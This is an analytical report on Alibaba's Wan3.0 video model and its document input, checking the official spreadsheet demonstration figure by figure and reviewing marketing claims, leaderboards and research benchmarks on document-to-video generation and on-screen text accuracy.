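It would therefore have a perfect clip to show almost nine times out of ten, while a customer who makes one clip would usually get one with an error.

Selected examples also leave out whole types of documents. According to Atlas Cloud, Alibaba promotes turning written reports into spoken summaries but has not published a demonstration. The taco recipe would fit on half a page, and AI-Driven Lab's deck had eight pages, far below the limit of 50. None of the demonstrations described here uses a scanned contract or a long report full of footnotes. Even Alibaba's published spreadsheet demonstration has several errors in its charts.

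Journalists have mostly tested other features. APPSO called document input one of Wan3.0's two major upgrades, but its leading examples are a 20-second music video, an anime short about a girl running to catch the last tram, and a scene from a television drama. These examples can show how well the model handles movement and style, but not how it reads a file. As of early December 2026, no journalist or researcher appears to have published a test of document input that includes the deck, the prompt and all the resulting clips.

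Atlas Cloud has run a larger comparison of video models that avoids some of these problems. It ran 49 cases, each with a fixed first frame, prompt and seed, once each on Wan2.7, Wan3.0 and ByteDance's Seedance 2.0. People reviewed every clip. The cases cover ten areas, including on-screen text and 30-second clips.

None of the 49 cases can include a document, because Wan3.0 rejects requests that combine a document with a fixed first frame. But a tester could adapt the approach to slides by replacing the first frame with a deck about an invented product and keeping the deck's figures out of the prompt. The tester would then run the prompt with several seeds and publish every clip, including the failures.

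## The spreadsheet demonstration, checked figure by figure

Of Alibaba's document demonstrations, the Excel one is the easiest to check because the video consists almost entirely of numbers. The workbook gives an international online retail business's monthly GMV (gross merchandise value, the total value of goods sold) in three regions for the first half of 2026.

Alibaba Cloud prints the full prompt in its developer guide and quotes so many cells in it that a reader can rebuild most of the sheet:

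| | Jan | Feb | Mar | Apr | May | Jun | Half-year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Southeast Asia | 580 | 640 | 750 | 880 | 1,050 | 1,280 | 5,180 |
| North America | 420 | 480 | 560 | 680 | 860 | 1,260 | 4,260 |
| Europe | 580 | 610 | 680 | 750 | 830 | 920 | 4,370 |
| Total | 1,580 | 1,730 | 1,990 | 2,310 | 2,740 | 3,460 | 13,810 |

The totals for February to May don't appear in the prompt. They are the sums of the regional figures.

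### A prompt that contains the answers

The prompt describes a 22-second film on a white background, in the style of an Apple presentation, with four parts:

1. Golden particles form a title. January's total slides in on the left and June's on the right, and a coral badge below them shows a growth rate.
2. Three lines, one for each region, rise from January to June. Each of the 18 points has a value label, and the chart has two axes and a legend.
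3. Six bars show North America's monthly sales. Five month-on-month growth rates appear beside them, followed by a large "+200%".
4. A ring chart shows the three regions' shares as coloured arcs without labels, while a number in the centre counts up to $138.1M.

Not counting the title and the axes, the model has to draw 34 figures in 22 seconds.

In its prompt, Alibaba Cloud gives both the cell location and the value for the sales figures. For example, it identifies the first number in the film as the value of cell B7, $1,580. The prompt includes the contents of 25 cells, as well as the growth rates and the narrator's exact lines.

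A correct "$1,580" on screen therefore doesn't prove that Wan3.0 read the workbook. As with the taco recipe, the model could in principle have made the same film from the prompt alone. The only sales figures it would have to get from the workbook are the totals for February to May, and the film doesn't use them.

A tester could check whether the model reads the spreadsheet by deleting the values from the prompt and keeping the cell locations, so that the model has to look up B7 itself. Changing B7 in the workbook to 1,640 and leaving the prompt alone would show which figure the model uses when the two disagree. A company that reuses a prompt every month needs to know this, since someone will eventually update the workbook and forget to change an old figure in the prompt.

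Writing out the values in the prompt leaves little for the model to extract from the spreadsheet. Whoever wrote this prompt had already picked the cells, calculated the growth rates, chosen the charts and written the narration. The prompt is more than 800 words long, for a table with 18 regional figures and their totals.

### Checking the prompt's arithmetic

Most of the arithmetic is right. The regional figures add up to the stated half-year totals, and those add up to 13,810. North America's sales tripled:

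(1,260 − 420) ÷ 420 = 2.00, or 200%

The five monthly growth rates for North America (14.3%, 16.7%, 21.4%, 26.5% and 46.5%) are also correct. Each is higher than the one before, so the narrator is right that growth accelerated every month. The claim that no region had a single dip is correct too.

The badge in the opening is a different matter. It appears below January's 1,580 and June's 3,460, which are 119% apart:

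(3,460 − 1,580) ÷ 1,580 ≈ 1.19

Yet the badge says +45.7%. According to the prompt, this figure comes from cell H8 and is the overall growth for the half-year. None of the quoted cells explains it as a growth rate, but dividing January's total by June's gives exactly this number:

1,580 ÷ 3,460 ≈ 0.457

Someone most likely divided the two totals the wrong way round. H8 could instead compare the half-year with the first half of 2025, in which case the figure may be correct but its placement is misleading. Either way, viewers see sales more than double, while the badge below shows growth of less than 50%.

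A film that shows +45.7% has perfect source fidelity on this figure because it matches the spreadsheet. If the spreadsheet is wrong, a faithful film will repeat the error, so a company that wants a correct film also has to check the spreadsheet.

The units are also confusing. The screen shows "$1,580" while the narrator says 15.8 million dollars. The two match only if the sheet lists amounts in tens of thousands of dollars, ten thousand being a standard counting unit in Chinese. Alibaba Cloud converts the amounts correctly for the narration and for the $138.1M in the ring chart, but elsewhere it just puts a dollar sign in front of the raw cell value. North America's last bar, for example, is labeled $1,260 for sales of $12.6 million.

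Two further instructions are impossible to follow exactly. The prompt has all three lines start from the same January position, although North America's 420 belongs below the other regions' 580. The narration is 59 words long, which takes almost 24 seconds at the prescribed 2.5 words per second, but the film lasts 22 seconds and is supposed to end with a second of silence. Some faults in the finished film could therefore come from the prompt rather than the model.

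### What the video shows

Atlas Cloud examined what it identifies as Alibaba's official video for this example, which lasts 23.04 seconds. The article's title promises an audit of every frame, but the audit covers 12 evenly spaced ones, or about one every two seconds. Setting its findings beside the prompt gives this comparison:

| Part of the film | In the prompt | In the audited frames |
|---|---|---|
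| Opening | $1,580, $3,460, +45.7% | The same |
| Legend of the line chart | Three region names | "Southeasta North America", then "North America" again |
| Vertical axis | A scale, with no numbers specified | 30, 60 and 70, equally spaced |
| Labels on the lines | From $420 to $1,280 | On the top line: $330, $335, two illegible labels, $3,970, $3,880 |
| Bars | Six: $420, $480, $560, $680, $860, $1,260 | Four: $1750, $1,580, $2,350, $2,580 |
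| Growth rates beside the bars | Five | Five |
| Centre of the ring | A count from 0 to $138.1M | $89,7M |

In the opening, at the 4-second mark, all three figures match the prompt, the commas are in the right places and no character is malformed.

In the frame at 12 seconds, the line chart is mostly wrong. The legend merges two region names into one, repeats one of them and omits a region. The axis is unusable as a scale because the distance from 30 to 60 is the same as the distance from 60 to 70. A correct axis for these sales might run from 0 to 1,400. This is one of the few places where the prompt didn't specify the numbers.

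The labels on the top line are worse, since the prompt specified every one. The first two are lower than any regional figure in the sheet, and the last two are about three times the highest one. North America, the fastest-growing region, tripled its sales in six months, while this line rises almost twelvefold. The line also drops at the end, from $3,970 to $3,880, although the narrator is supposed to say there was no dip.

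None of the four bar labels is a North American figure. The bars' heights don't match the labels either, since the shortest bar has the second-highest number. The first label is also missing its comma.

Five growth rates is the right number for six months of sales, but two of the six bars are missing. Atlas Cloud counts the five rates as another mistake because they appear next to only four bars. The audit doesn't list the percentages, so it is unclear whether they are right.

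### Did the values survive?

Atlas Cloud concludes that Wan3.0 reproduces cell values correctly and makes mistakes only in the parts around them, such as legends, axes and punctuation. It calls every mistake a drawing error and assures finance teams that their figures "do not silently mutate".

The comparison with the prompt contradicts this. North America's sales should start at $420, but the first bar is labelled "$1750". That label is legible and plausible but wrong, as a silent change would be. It has four digits and shares only the final zero with 420, so it isn't a badly drawn version of that number. Of the eight chart labels legible in the audit, four on the line and four on the bars, none matches the value in the prompt.

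The audit seems to have missed this because it checked the opening figures against the cells but judged the chart labels mainly by whether they made sense together. That catches a short bar with a high number, but not that the number doesn't match any month in North America's row.

It is less clear whether the wrong values are reading errors or drawing errors. The prompt already contained the correct values, so the model didn't need to find them in the workbook. This suggests the error arose after the prompt was submitted. The video model may have filled the chart with shapes that look like prices, or prompt rewriting may have dropped or altered some values first.

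The bar labels are closer to the totals for all regions than to North America's sales, a faint sign that the model may have read the wrong row of the workbook and then drawn some digits incorrectly. "$1,580" is January's total, "$1750" is one digit away from February's 1,730, and "$2,350" is one digit away from April's 2,310. However, the fourth label fits no total well, and the first two are in the wrong order. With six totals to choose from, a few near matches could easily be chance.

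The contrast between the opening and the charts is much clearer. All three figures in the opening are correct, and they are large and nearly alone on the screen. The line chart needs 18 small labels at once, in a part that lasts five or six seconds. The glasses film described earlier, with three correct figures, also had few numbers to draw. The figures' size and how crowded they are probably matter more here than whether they came from a spreadsheet cell.

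### How reliable the comparison is

The audited video may not come from exactly this prompt. Atlas Cloud credits the video to Alibaba's handbook for creators. According to Atlas Cloud's *How to Write Wan 3.0 Prompts*, that handbook circulated with early access and contains 19 examples with prompts in Chinese, but the developer guide prints this prompt in English. The prompt also refers to three reference images for chart style, while the guide lists only the workbook as input, so Alibaba may have edited the example between versions.

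The two versions must be close, though, because the audited film has the same requested length, opening figures, badge, caption and charts.

Some of the labels are also wrong regardless of the version. If the opening shows the totals for all regions, June's total is $3,460, so no single region can have reached $3,880 or $3,970. The first bar's label of $1750 is also too high, whether the bar shows one region's January sales or the total for all regions, because the opening's figure for January is $1,580.

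The "$89,7M" in the ring chart may come from a frame captured mid-count. The number is supposed to rise from zero to $138.1M, and would be roughly this amount about two-thirds of the way through. The comma in place of a decimal point would still be a mistake in an English-language film. Atlas Cloud doesn't report the final number, which would show whether the count reached the right total.

Timing is a weaker explanation for the bars. They rise one after another, so a frame could show only four of the six. But the growth rates should appear only once all the bars are in place, and five growth rates were already visible. Timing also doesn't explain the $2,580 figure, because a number counting up to $1,260 wouldn't pass through it.

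Alibaba's developer guide has a column for the finished video next to the prompt, so anyone can repeat the check there. Pausing at the end of each part would work better than sampling at regular intervals, because the animations should be complete by then.

One clip can't establish an error rate, but Alibaba did choose this one as an official example.

### Fewer and larger numbers

Atlas Cloud suggests designing the film around these weaknesses. In its instructions, it rules out legends, numbered axes and more than two data series on screen at a time, and uses large standalone numerals and a single coloured badge instead. The user quotes every figure in the prompt, then pauses the finished clip at each number and compares it with the source.

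The company tried this out with other models. A language model turned a pasted table into a script, an image model drew the opening frame, and Wan2.7 animated it. The instructions kept the camera still because the model may redraw the text whenever the camera moves. The clip got both opening figures right ($1,580 and $3,460), and the three bars that followed also had correct labels, the lowest being $1,580, the middle one $2,480 and the highest $3,460. It was silent and lasted five seconds instead of the requested ten. It also provides little evidence of what Wan3.0 can do, since that model wasn't used.

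Atlas Cloud describes its table as the same spreadsheet, but the numbers differ from Alibaba's. In the new table, the rise from 1,580 to 3,460 is for North America alone, and the total for all regions goes from 3,100 to 7,520. The table repeats the +45.7% growth rate, which is still wrong because North America's increase is again 119%. A person who only compares the clip with the source would approve the badge, since the source contains the same mistake, so the final check also has to include recalculating the percentages.

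The simpler design also has no legend, so viewers can't tell which region each coral, teal or amber bar represents. The figure $1,580 appears twice, first as North America's sales in January and then as Europe's in June. Putting a region's name in large letters beside its number would help, but the model would have more text to draw.

Trends are harder to convey with a few large numerals. In Alibaba's original table, North America overtakes Europe in May and almost catches Southeast Asia in June, which would be obvious at a glance in a correct line chart.

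*Wan 3.0 for Enterprise Workflow*, which Atlas Cloud published after it began selling access to Wan3.0, is more cautious than the company's audit. It advises against relying on generated frames for exact chart labels or prices and recommends adding them afterwards as captions or overlays. For a monthly report, it suggests keeping all the numbers out of the generated picture.

That is the safer advice for a film about sales figures. Excel can draw the line chart with a correct legend and axis, and an editor can cut it into the film. Wan3.0 would then supply the opening animation, the background and the music. But the company would be making its charts by hand again, which uploading the workbook was meant to avoid.

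## What Alibaba reported about better analysis of information

Gigazine wrote in its headline that Wan3.0's information analysis had become much more accurate, but it gave no score or test to support this. A company with slides to convert would probably take the headline to mean that Wan3.0 makes fewer reading errors than its predecessor, but Alibaba's own launch statements are vaguer.

### Where the wording comes from

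Yicai published the fullest version of Alibaba's announcement on 7 August, the day after public testing began. The page's keywords include "advertisement" and "Alibaba Cloud", so Alibaba probably wrote the text, even where it reads like a journalist's judgement. 凤凰网科技 made many of the same points the evening before. 每日经济新闻 (*阿里视频生成大模型Wan3.0正式上线*, 2026) credited the wording of its report on the general release to Alibaba Cloud's official social media account. Agreement between these outlets therefore adds no independent evidence.

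In the Yicai text, the sentence closest to Gigazine's headline is Alibaba's statement that Wan3.0 strives to reproduce and present both real scenes and "digital information" precisely. This is an aim rather than a result, and it concerns what appears on screen. Gigazine may have turned a sentence like this into a claim about analysis.

### Reading, obeying and looking good

"Better analysis of information" could mean three different things for the kettle manufacturer. It could mean that Wan3.0 extracts information more accurately, so it takes the new kettle's capacity of 1.7 litres from the slide instead of last year's 1.5. It could mean that Wan3.0 follows prompts more closely, so it shows the capacity first and the price last, as the user asked. Or it could mean that its charts look better, though a better-looking chart could still show the wrong capacity.

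Of Alibaba's six statements below, three concern prompts or appearance, and only one concerns reading:

| Alibaba's statement | Made at | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Wan3.0 accepts documents for the first time | Public test | The model can read files, but how well is left open |
| Wan3.0 is turning from a video generator into a means of conveying information | Public test | None of the three, since it describes a purpose |
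| Strong prompt engineering and instruction following lie behind document input | Public test | Prompt following |
| Charts, data and interfaces look better | Public test | Appearance |
| Instruction following has improved since the public test | General release | Prompt following |
| Consistency across shots, sound and editing have improved since the public test | General release | None of the three |

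Alibaba's most informative statement is about prompt engineering. The company described the prompt as the hub that coordinates the inputs and controls what the video expresses, and it credited document input to prompt engineering rather than to any technique for reading tables or recognising characters. This fits the prompt-writing design described earlier, but the statement is advertising copy and therefore weak evidence of how the system was engineered.

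In English, Alibaba described documents as "static, text-heavy data" for the model to transform, according to Morphic's *Video generation*. Customers can learn from this description what the feature is for, but not how often it gets a figure right.

Alibaba announced four improvements at the general release, after 18 days of public testing. 凤凰网科技 listed all four, and TechNode reported all but editing. Better instruction following could indirectly help videos stay faithful to their sources. If a user tells the model to copy every number from the slides and invent none, a model that follows instructions better may invent fewer. It still has to find the right numbers, and Alibaba didn't list document reading among the improvements.

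Business customers who tested the model didn't single out its reading either. 电脑商情在线 (*阿里巴巴推出视频大模型Wan3.0*, 2026) summed up their feedback as "stable, realistic, textured". Its examples are a 30-second car chase and a girl whose eyes, hair and white veil look natural beside shining water. The only remark about information is that the model keeps it flowing smoothly, which the site lists under visual quality.

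### No earlier score to beat

Wan2.7-Video didn't accept documents, so it has no error rate for reading them. Alibaba can say that Wan3.0 has gained the ability to read documents, but calling it "greatly improved" requires an earlier result to compare it with.

Alibaba's announcements include neither of two comparisons that the company could have made. The first is between the public test version and the released version on the same files, since both accept documents. The second is between Wan3.0 and the workaround that users of the older model needed, which was summarising the slides with a chatbot and pasting the summary into the prompt. The second would be more useful to a business because it would show whether the built-in feature makes fewer mistakes than two separate tools.

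Such a score would naturally appear in a technical report. The Wan team published several reports on related models in July 2026, shortly before the public test. *Wan 3.0 Ecosystem Signals* (2026), a community article on Hugging Face, describes one of these models, Wan-Dancer, which generates dance videos about a minute long from music. Success at that task doesn't show whether Wan3.0 can read a price list.

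### The weaknesses Alibaba admitted

Alibaba conceded near the end of the announcement in Yicai that Wan3.0 could still improve in sound quality and text accuracy. This is one of the more credible statements in the announcement, because companies rarely volunteer weaknesses in promotional copy.

Alibaba listed sound quality among the improvements at the general release, but not text accuracy. It may have improved the text without mentioning it, but it had publicly named the problem less than three weeks earlier and had good reason to announce progress. The omission therefore suggests that any gain was small.

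"Accuracy of text" most naturally refers to errors in how characters are drawn. It might also cover numbers that are clearly drawn but wrong, like those in the charts of Alibaba's spreadsheet demonstration. Alibaba didn't say which it meant, or how often either kind of error occurs.

ByteDance, Alibaba's main Chinese rival, has the same difficulties. It named text-rendering accuracy and audio distortion among the limitations of its Seedance 2.0 model, according to *ByteDance Bids for Video Leadership*, an article from DeepLearning.AI. Switching to another leading video model therefore wouldn't necessarily fix garbled labels.

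### Wan3.0 in the public rankings

At the general release, eWeek cautioned that nobody had independently verified Alibaba's claims about consistent characters and synchronised speech. Independent rankings followed quickly.

*AA-Video-I2V v1.1*, from the AI benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, ranks AI models on turning a picture into a video clip with sound. Atlas Cloud's *Wan 3.0 Tops the Video Edit Arena* reports the same company's ranking for video editing. IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026) covers Arena, a website where users vote on AI models, and 快科技's *中国AI视频模型比拼* (2026) covers SuperCLUE, a Chinese benchmark.

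| Ranking | Source | Date in 2026 | Wan3.0's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video editing with sound | Atlas Cloud | August | First, with 1,189 points (±7) |
| Arena, video | IT之家 | 31 August to 6 September | In the top three on its first appearance |
| SuperCLUE, image-to-video | 快科技 | 23 October | Second among Chinese models, with 66.63 points |
| Image-to-video with sound | Artificial Analysis | October or soon after | Fifth, with 1,127 points (±16) |

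Artificial Analysis uses Elo scores, a system best known from chess, in which the gap between two scores predicts how often one side wins. In the image-to-video ranking, MiniMax H3 leads with 1,140 points, 13 more than Wan3.0. The predicted share of votes for Wan3.0 in a direct comparison is:

1 ÷ (1 + 10^(13/400)) ≈ 0.48

Voters would therefore choose Wan3.0 over the leader almost half the time. The gap is so small that Artificial Analysis says Wan3.0 could plausibly rank anywhere from first to seventh.

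For animating pictures, unlike for reading documents, an earlier score is available for comparison. Wan2.7 is in seventh place with 1,085 points on a version of Artificial Analysis' *Image to Video Leaderboard (With Audio)* from before Wan3.0 joined. Subtracting that from Wan3.0's 1,127 would be misleading because the two versions set their scales differently. But both include Kling 3.0 Pro, a model from the Chinese company Kuaishou. Wan2.7 was 13 points ahead of it, and Wan3.0 is 127 points ahead.

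That suggests a gain of 114 points. But the voters also changed between the two versions, and several other models gained up to about 30 points on Kling without being replaced by new versions. Subtracting 30 points for such a shift leaves a gain of at least 84. With an 84-point gain, voters would prefer Wan3.0 to Wan2.7 about 62% of the time, so Wan3.0 has very probably improved at animating pictures.

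SuperCLUE's total is the average of two scores, basic ability and applications. Wan3.0 beat the overall winner, MiniMax H3, by 68.51 to 67.10 on basic ability but lost by 64.75 to 75.82 on applications. SuperCLUE gives zero points for any task that a model can't complete because of content moderation, a length limit or restrictions on showing real people. ByteDance's Seedance 2.5 lost points this way and finished two points behind Wan3.0, so Wan3.0's lead over it may reflect those zeros rather than better videos.

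### What the voters see

Artificial Analysis' *Video Generation Benchmarking Methodology* explains how the company collects votes. An evaluator watches two clips made from the same prompt by different models, without knowing which model made which. The evaluator can pick the better clip only after each has played for at least eight seconds. The company screens evaluators in advance and doesn't count votes from the general public. In the text-to-video rankings, about one comparison in five is a check with a widely agreed answer, and the company discards all votes from any session that fails these checks.

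Arena also hides the models' names from its voters. IT之家 notes that the results reflect users' subjective preferences and don't measure ability in absolute terms.

In a preference vote, a clip with wrong information can win. Suppose one model's clip shows the kettle in a sunlit kitchen with the label "1.1 litres", and another's shows it under flat lighting with the correct label, "1.7 litres". Many people would choose the sunlit kitchen, especially if they didn't check the label against the prompt. Even a careful vote would only establish which clip was better, so one model would still win if both labels were wrong.

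None of Artificial Analysis' six video benchmarks uses a document. Two give the model only a prompt, two add a picture that becomes the first frame, and two supply a video clip to edit. The clips normally last ten seconds, a third of Wan3.0's maximum.

Some of the prompts resemble business tasks. The current set includes explainers and animated data visualisations, and one category tests on-screen text, including long passages and strings of characters that aren't words. A high score in that category would be good evidence that a model makes few drawing errors, but not that it reads files correctly. Even if a starting picture showed a slide, the main challenge would be to keep its lettering intact while the picture moves.

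Like document input, video editing, where Wan3.0 ranked first in August, requires the model to stay faithful to material the user supplied. In one of Atlas Cloud's sample tasks, the user asks for a warmer sunset over a beach, with the shoreline, horizon and movement of the waves unchanged. An evaluator can check this by comparing the two clips, but checking a clip made from a 50-page report would require reading the report first.

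## Controlled studies of making videos from documents

Researchers have measured whether a source's content reaches the viewer intact by using quizzes and by comparing on-screen text with the text requested. Votes in public rankings don't measure this. Most studies of making videos from documents are about narrated academic talks. Two studies used Wan3.0 or its video generator, but neither gave it a document.

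### Assembled and fully generated videos

Videos made from documents are either assembled or fully generated. For an assembled video, a language model reads the document and writes slides and narration, ordinary programs typeset the text and draw the charts, and a synthetic voice reads the narration. For a fully generated video, a video model such as Wan3.0 produces every frame.

| | Assembled | Fully generated |
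|---|---|---|
| Exact text | A program draws the letters from a font | The model draws the letters as pixels and can get them wrong |
| Length | Several minutes | At most 30 seconds with Wan3.0 |
| New imagery | Only what someone supplies or generates separately | Any scene the model can produce |
| Correcting one figure | Change the slide and the narration, then export again | Generate the clip again, or cover the figure in editing software |

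The last row matters most to a company whose price changes the day before a launch. The company can correct the price in an assembled video without changing anything else, whereas a new clip from Wan3.0 may show the right price but a different kettle.

Assembled videos can still be wrong, but since the font rules out most drawing errors, a wrong figure is usually a reading error.

Some systems mix the two methods. *Preacher* (2025), which turns research papers into videos, uses separate models for still images, moving footage, speech and a talking presenter.

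Google's NotebookLM, which makes videos from uploaded documents, appears closer to assembly. In *VideoAgent*, Liang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested it on research papers and found that its videos reused some of the papers' figures and tables but left out many.

### Research papers turned into talks

The most detailed study of assembled videos is *Paper2Video* (Zhu, Lin and Shou, 2025). It collects 101 AI conference papers with their authors' recorded presentations, and includes the original slides for about 40% of them. The papers average 29 pages, and the talks average 16 slides and just over six minutes.

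The team also built PaperTalker, which makes such a talk automatically:

1. A language model reads the paper's source files and writes slides in LaTeX, a typesetting language common in science. A program compiles the slides, and the model repairs any errors that the program reports.
2. When text or a figure doesn't fit on a slide, a program produces several versions with different sizes, and a model that can interpret images picks the best one.
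3. A model looks at each finished slide and writes the narration sentence by sentence, noting where the viewer should look.
4. Speech software reads the narration in an imitation of the author's voice, and a cursor moves to the noted places in time with the speech.
5. Another model animates a portrait of the author. It handles each slide separately, so the system can process several at once.

PaperTalker writes the narration from the slides, not from the paper, so the narration can repeat a misread figure from a slide. A match between the narration and the slide's label is therefore not evidence that either is right.

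Zhu and colleagues used four measures. They compared the generated slides, subtitles and voice with the paper authors' own, had an AI model choose the better of two videos, and tested whether a model could match a speaker to the right work after seeing a short excerpt. The fourth measure, a quiz called PresentQuiz, is the most relevant to how faithfully a video conveys its source. A language model writes four-option multiple-choice questions from the paper, and an AI model watches the video and answers them. The questions cover both details and general understanding.

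| Video | Average length | Detail questions | Understanding questions | Wins against authors' video |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authors' own | 375 seconds | 73.8% | 90.8% | – |
| PaperTalker | 234 seconds | 84.2% | 95.1% | 17.0% |
| PresentAgent, an earlier slide-and-speech system | 430 seconds | 54.8% | 65.4% | 2.0% |
| Google's Veo 3 | 8 seconds | 36.7% | 58.5% | 1.2% |
| Wan2.2 | 4 seconds | 25.1% | 55.1% | 1.1% |

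PaperTalker's videos scored higher than the authors' own on the quiz but won only 17% of direct comparisons with them. Ten human participants also ranked the authors' videos first and PaperTalker's second. The results probably differ because the quiz questions come from the paper, and a good speaker deliberately leaves out much of it. The quiz therefore favors videos that cover more of the paper, and crowded slides are less of a problem for an AI viewer than for a person.

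Guessing among four options gives 25%, so Wan2.2's clips conveyed practically no details. But the AI viewer scored 55.1% on understanding with the same silent, four-second clips. They can't have contained the answers to half the questions, so the viewer must have worked out many answers from the questions' wording or from what it already knew. PaperTalker's 95.1% therefore overstates how much its videos taught the viewer. Zhu and colleagues don't report a test without any video, which would have shown by how much.

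The Wan2.2 result is also a poor predictor of Wan3.0's performance, because Wan3.0's clips can be more than seven times as long and include speech. Wan2.2 received a prompt based on the paper, not the paper itself. Alibaba may have built Wan3.0's document input in a similar way, so the setup is more informative than the score.

### Subtracting what the viewer already knew

Chen, Lin and Shou (2025), in *Code2Video*, corrected for prior knowledge in a study of educational videos. They told an AI viewer to treat everything it knew about a topic as inaccessible and gave it a quiz. Then they showed it the video and repeated the quiz. The score is the improvement:

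score = accuracy with the video − accuracy without it

Code2Video, a system described in a paper of the same name, writes programs for Manim, a tool for mathematical animation. Its best version scored 86.0, compared with 97.1 for professionally made lessons, 2.5 for Veo 3 and 0.0 for Wan2.2. In a separate test with school pupils and undergraduates, viewers of Code2Video's lessons answered 80.3% of questions correctly, compared with 8.0% for viewers of Veo 3's clips.

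Length again explains part of the gap, since Veo 3's clips lasted eight seconds and Code2Video's lessons in the human test lasted about two minutes. The input was a topic of a few words, so the study doesn't test document reading. The model also still had the knowledge it was told to ignore.

### VideoAgent and ResearchStudio-Reel

VideoAgent, built by Liang and colleagues, splits a paper into text and a library of figures, tables and equations. It turns the user's requests, such as an explanation for a thirteen-year-old, into settings and an outline. It then writes code that produces PowerPoint slides and, for processes that need explaining, Manim animations. A video costs about $0.35 on average.

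The team tested it on 50 papers with four multiple-choice questions each. The AI model GPT-4o and 16 graduate students answered the questions after watching the videos.

| Video | Quiz, GPT-4o | Quiz, students | Slides with a figure or table that supports the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authors' own | 97.0% | 90.0% | 88.6% |
| VideoAgent with Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.5% | 87.5% | 79.2% |
| NotebookLM | 99.0% | 86.0% | 32.0% |
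| Pictory | 85.5% | 74.0% | – |

The automated quiz is too easy to separate good systems. It has 200 questions in total, so VideoAgent's lead over NotebookLM is one answer. Even Pictory, whose pictures had little to do with the papers, scored 85.5%. The students' scores are more useful, but their margins of error, 4 to 7.5 points, are larger than the gaps between the top three.

Students given NotebookLM's videos did well on the quiz although few of the slides had a suitable figure, presumably because the narration supplied the answers. A quiz can therefore fail to detect a wrong label on screen if the narrator gives the right number, so a test of source fidelity should score the visuals and the narration separately.

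*ResearchStudio-Reel* (Dai, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) focuses on keeping the result editable. The system extracts a paper's text and figures once, then uses them for a poster, a talk video and a blog article. For the video, it plans a narration of the requested length, builds a PowerPoint deck and adds speech, subtitles and highlights. The user gets both the deck and the video.

To correct a number, the author changes it in PowerPoint and exports the video again. If the narrator also says the number, the author must change the script too, but the rest of the speech can be kept because the system records each section separately.

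Automatic checks look for missing sound, empty subtitles, blank frames, overflowing text and a wrong running time. They don't compare the video's figures with the paper, so a misread number could pass all of them. The study's quality scores are for posters. One AI judge preferred the generated posters to the authors' own for 74 of 100 papers, and another did for 95. Dai and colleagues compared their videos with other systems' videos only by their features.

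### Text benchmarks, including one with Wan3.0

Studies of on-screen text are more relevant to Wan3.0's main weakness. In an early study, *T2VTextBench* (2025), people rated the text in clips of about four seconds from ten models. Later benchmarks use longer texts and automatic scoring.

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *VTR-Bench*, tested Wan3.0 and ten other models on 300 prompts for scenes such as advertisements, science videos and app screens. Each prompt spells out the text that should appear, typically about 100 words in several places. The clips last ten seconds, and those from Wan3.0 have a resolution of 720p. An AI model transcribes the text in each clip, and a program calculates the word error rate:

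word error rate = (wrong + missing + extra words) ÷ words requested

The score is capped at 1, and lower is better. Wan3.0 came first with 0.250, ahead of MiniMax H3 with 0.447 and ByteDance's Seedance 2.5 with 0.641. Wan2.2-5B, a small older model, scored 0.996, close to the worst possible score. Wan3.0 also led in each of the five categories, with scores ranging from 0.206 for science videos to 0.340 for cultural scenes.

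This is the best evidence that Wan3.0 draws text better than its competitors, but it also suggests that the text is unreliable. At this rate, a clip with 100 words would contain about 25 errors. Most product films should be easier because they need far fewer words.

Alibaba makes both Wan3.0 and the AI transcriber, Qwen3.8-27B, but the transcriber's error rates closely matched those of three human transcribers on 100 clips, so favouritism is unlikely. The transcriber reads each text at its clearest moment, so a label that is right for a second and then dissolves can still score well.

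The benchmark results also confirm that a model can produce good pictures but bad text. Kling 3.0 and Seedance 2.5 met about 79% of the requirements for scene and movement, but their word error rates were 0.979 and 0.641.

Huang and colleagues reduced MiniMax H3's error rate from 0.447 to 0.302 by generating a still image with the text, checking it, and then animating it. Wan3.0 can't combine a document with a fixed first frame, so a user trying this with slides would have to pick out the figures beforehand.

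### When a wrong number scores well

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested older Wan models, but not Wan3.0, in *TextVBench*. They scored individual characters in the text and checked whether the text stayed the same from frame to frame. Out of 100 points, Wan2.1 scored 18.1, the two versions of Wan2.2 scored 34.6 and 43.9, and MiniMax H3 had the highest score, 68.3.

Text in a generated video can stay steady from frame to frame and still be wrong. In one clip, a sign that should have read "Bakery Corner" read only "Corner" for nearly the whole clip. Text from the larger Wan2.2 model scored higher for steadiness than for correctness in 78% of clips. Checking a second frame is therefore a weak way to catch a wrong price.

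Neither benchmark gives extra weight to errors in numbers. Zhang and colleagues remove spaces and punctuation before comparing characters, so the kettle's "1.7 litres" becomes the eight characters "17litres". Three possible mistakes would then receive these scores for a single frame:

| Label in the video | Wrong characters | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7 litrse | 2 of 8 | 0.75 |
| 1.1 litres | 1 of 8 | 0.875 |
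| 17 litres | 0 of 8 | 1.00 |

These benchmarks give the lowest score to a harmless misspelling and full marks to a kettle ten times too large. They are useful for comparing models' lettering, but a company that needs correct prices and measurements has to check the numbers separately.

TextVBench also measured how much text survived when models turned images such as app screens, product packaging and printed pages into video. The average score fell from 77.3 for images with one to five pieces of text to 35.1 for those with more than 15. Text length and layout also varied, so the number of pieces may not be the only cause. Still, a photograph of the kettle with one logo is probably a safer reference image than a crowded slide.

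*AVGen-Bench* (2026) also found that models generally render text correctly when it is short and large and the prompt gives the exact wording. This is consistent with Alibaba's spreadsheet film, in which the opening is correct but the charts are faulty.

### Charts drawn by a program

None of these text benchmarks measures whether a generated bar has the right height. The closest study of charts, *DATAREEL* (Mahbub, Aziz and colleagues, 2026), concerns assembled videos. The team collected 328 animated chart clips from 14 YouTube channels, most of them under 20 seconds long. A model receives the data behind a clip, the clip's message, a target length and an image that shows the style, and writes code for a new animation with subtitles.

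As long as the code uses the table's values, the chart is in proportion. North America's bar for January, at 420, would be exactly a third as high as June's, at 1,260. But up to 39.8% of the programs from open-weight models failed to run, and even the best models often produced charts that didn't move or subtitles out of sync with the animation.

### How much applies to Wan3.0

The studies that report results for a Wan model cover three versions:

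| Study | Wan version | Input | Result for Wan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Wan2.2 | A topic | 0.0 on the adjusted quiz |
| Zhu and colleagues | Wan2.2 | A prompt based on a paper | 25.1% on detail questions |
| Zhang and colleagues | Wan2.1 and Wan2.2 | A prompt with the exact text | 18.1 to 43.9 out of 100 |
| Huang and colleagues | Wan2.2 and Wan3.0 | A prompt with the exact text | Word error rates of 0.996 and 0.250 |

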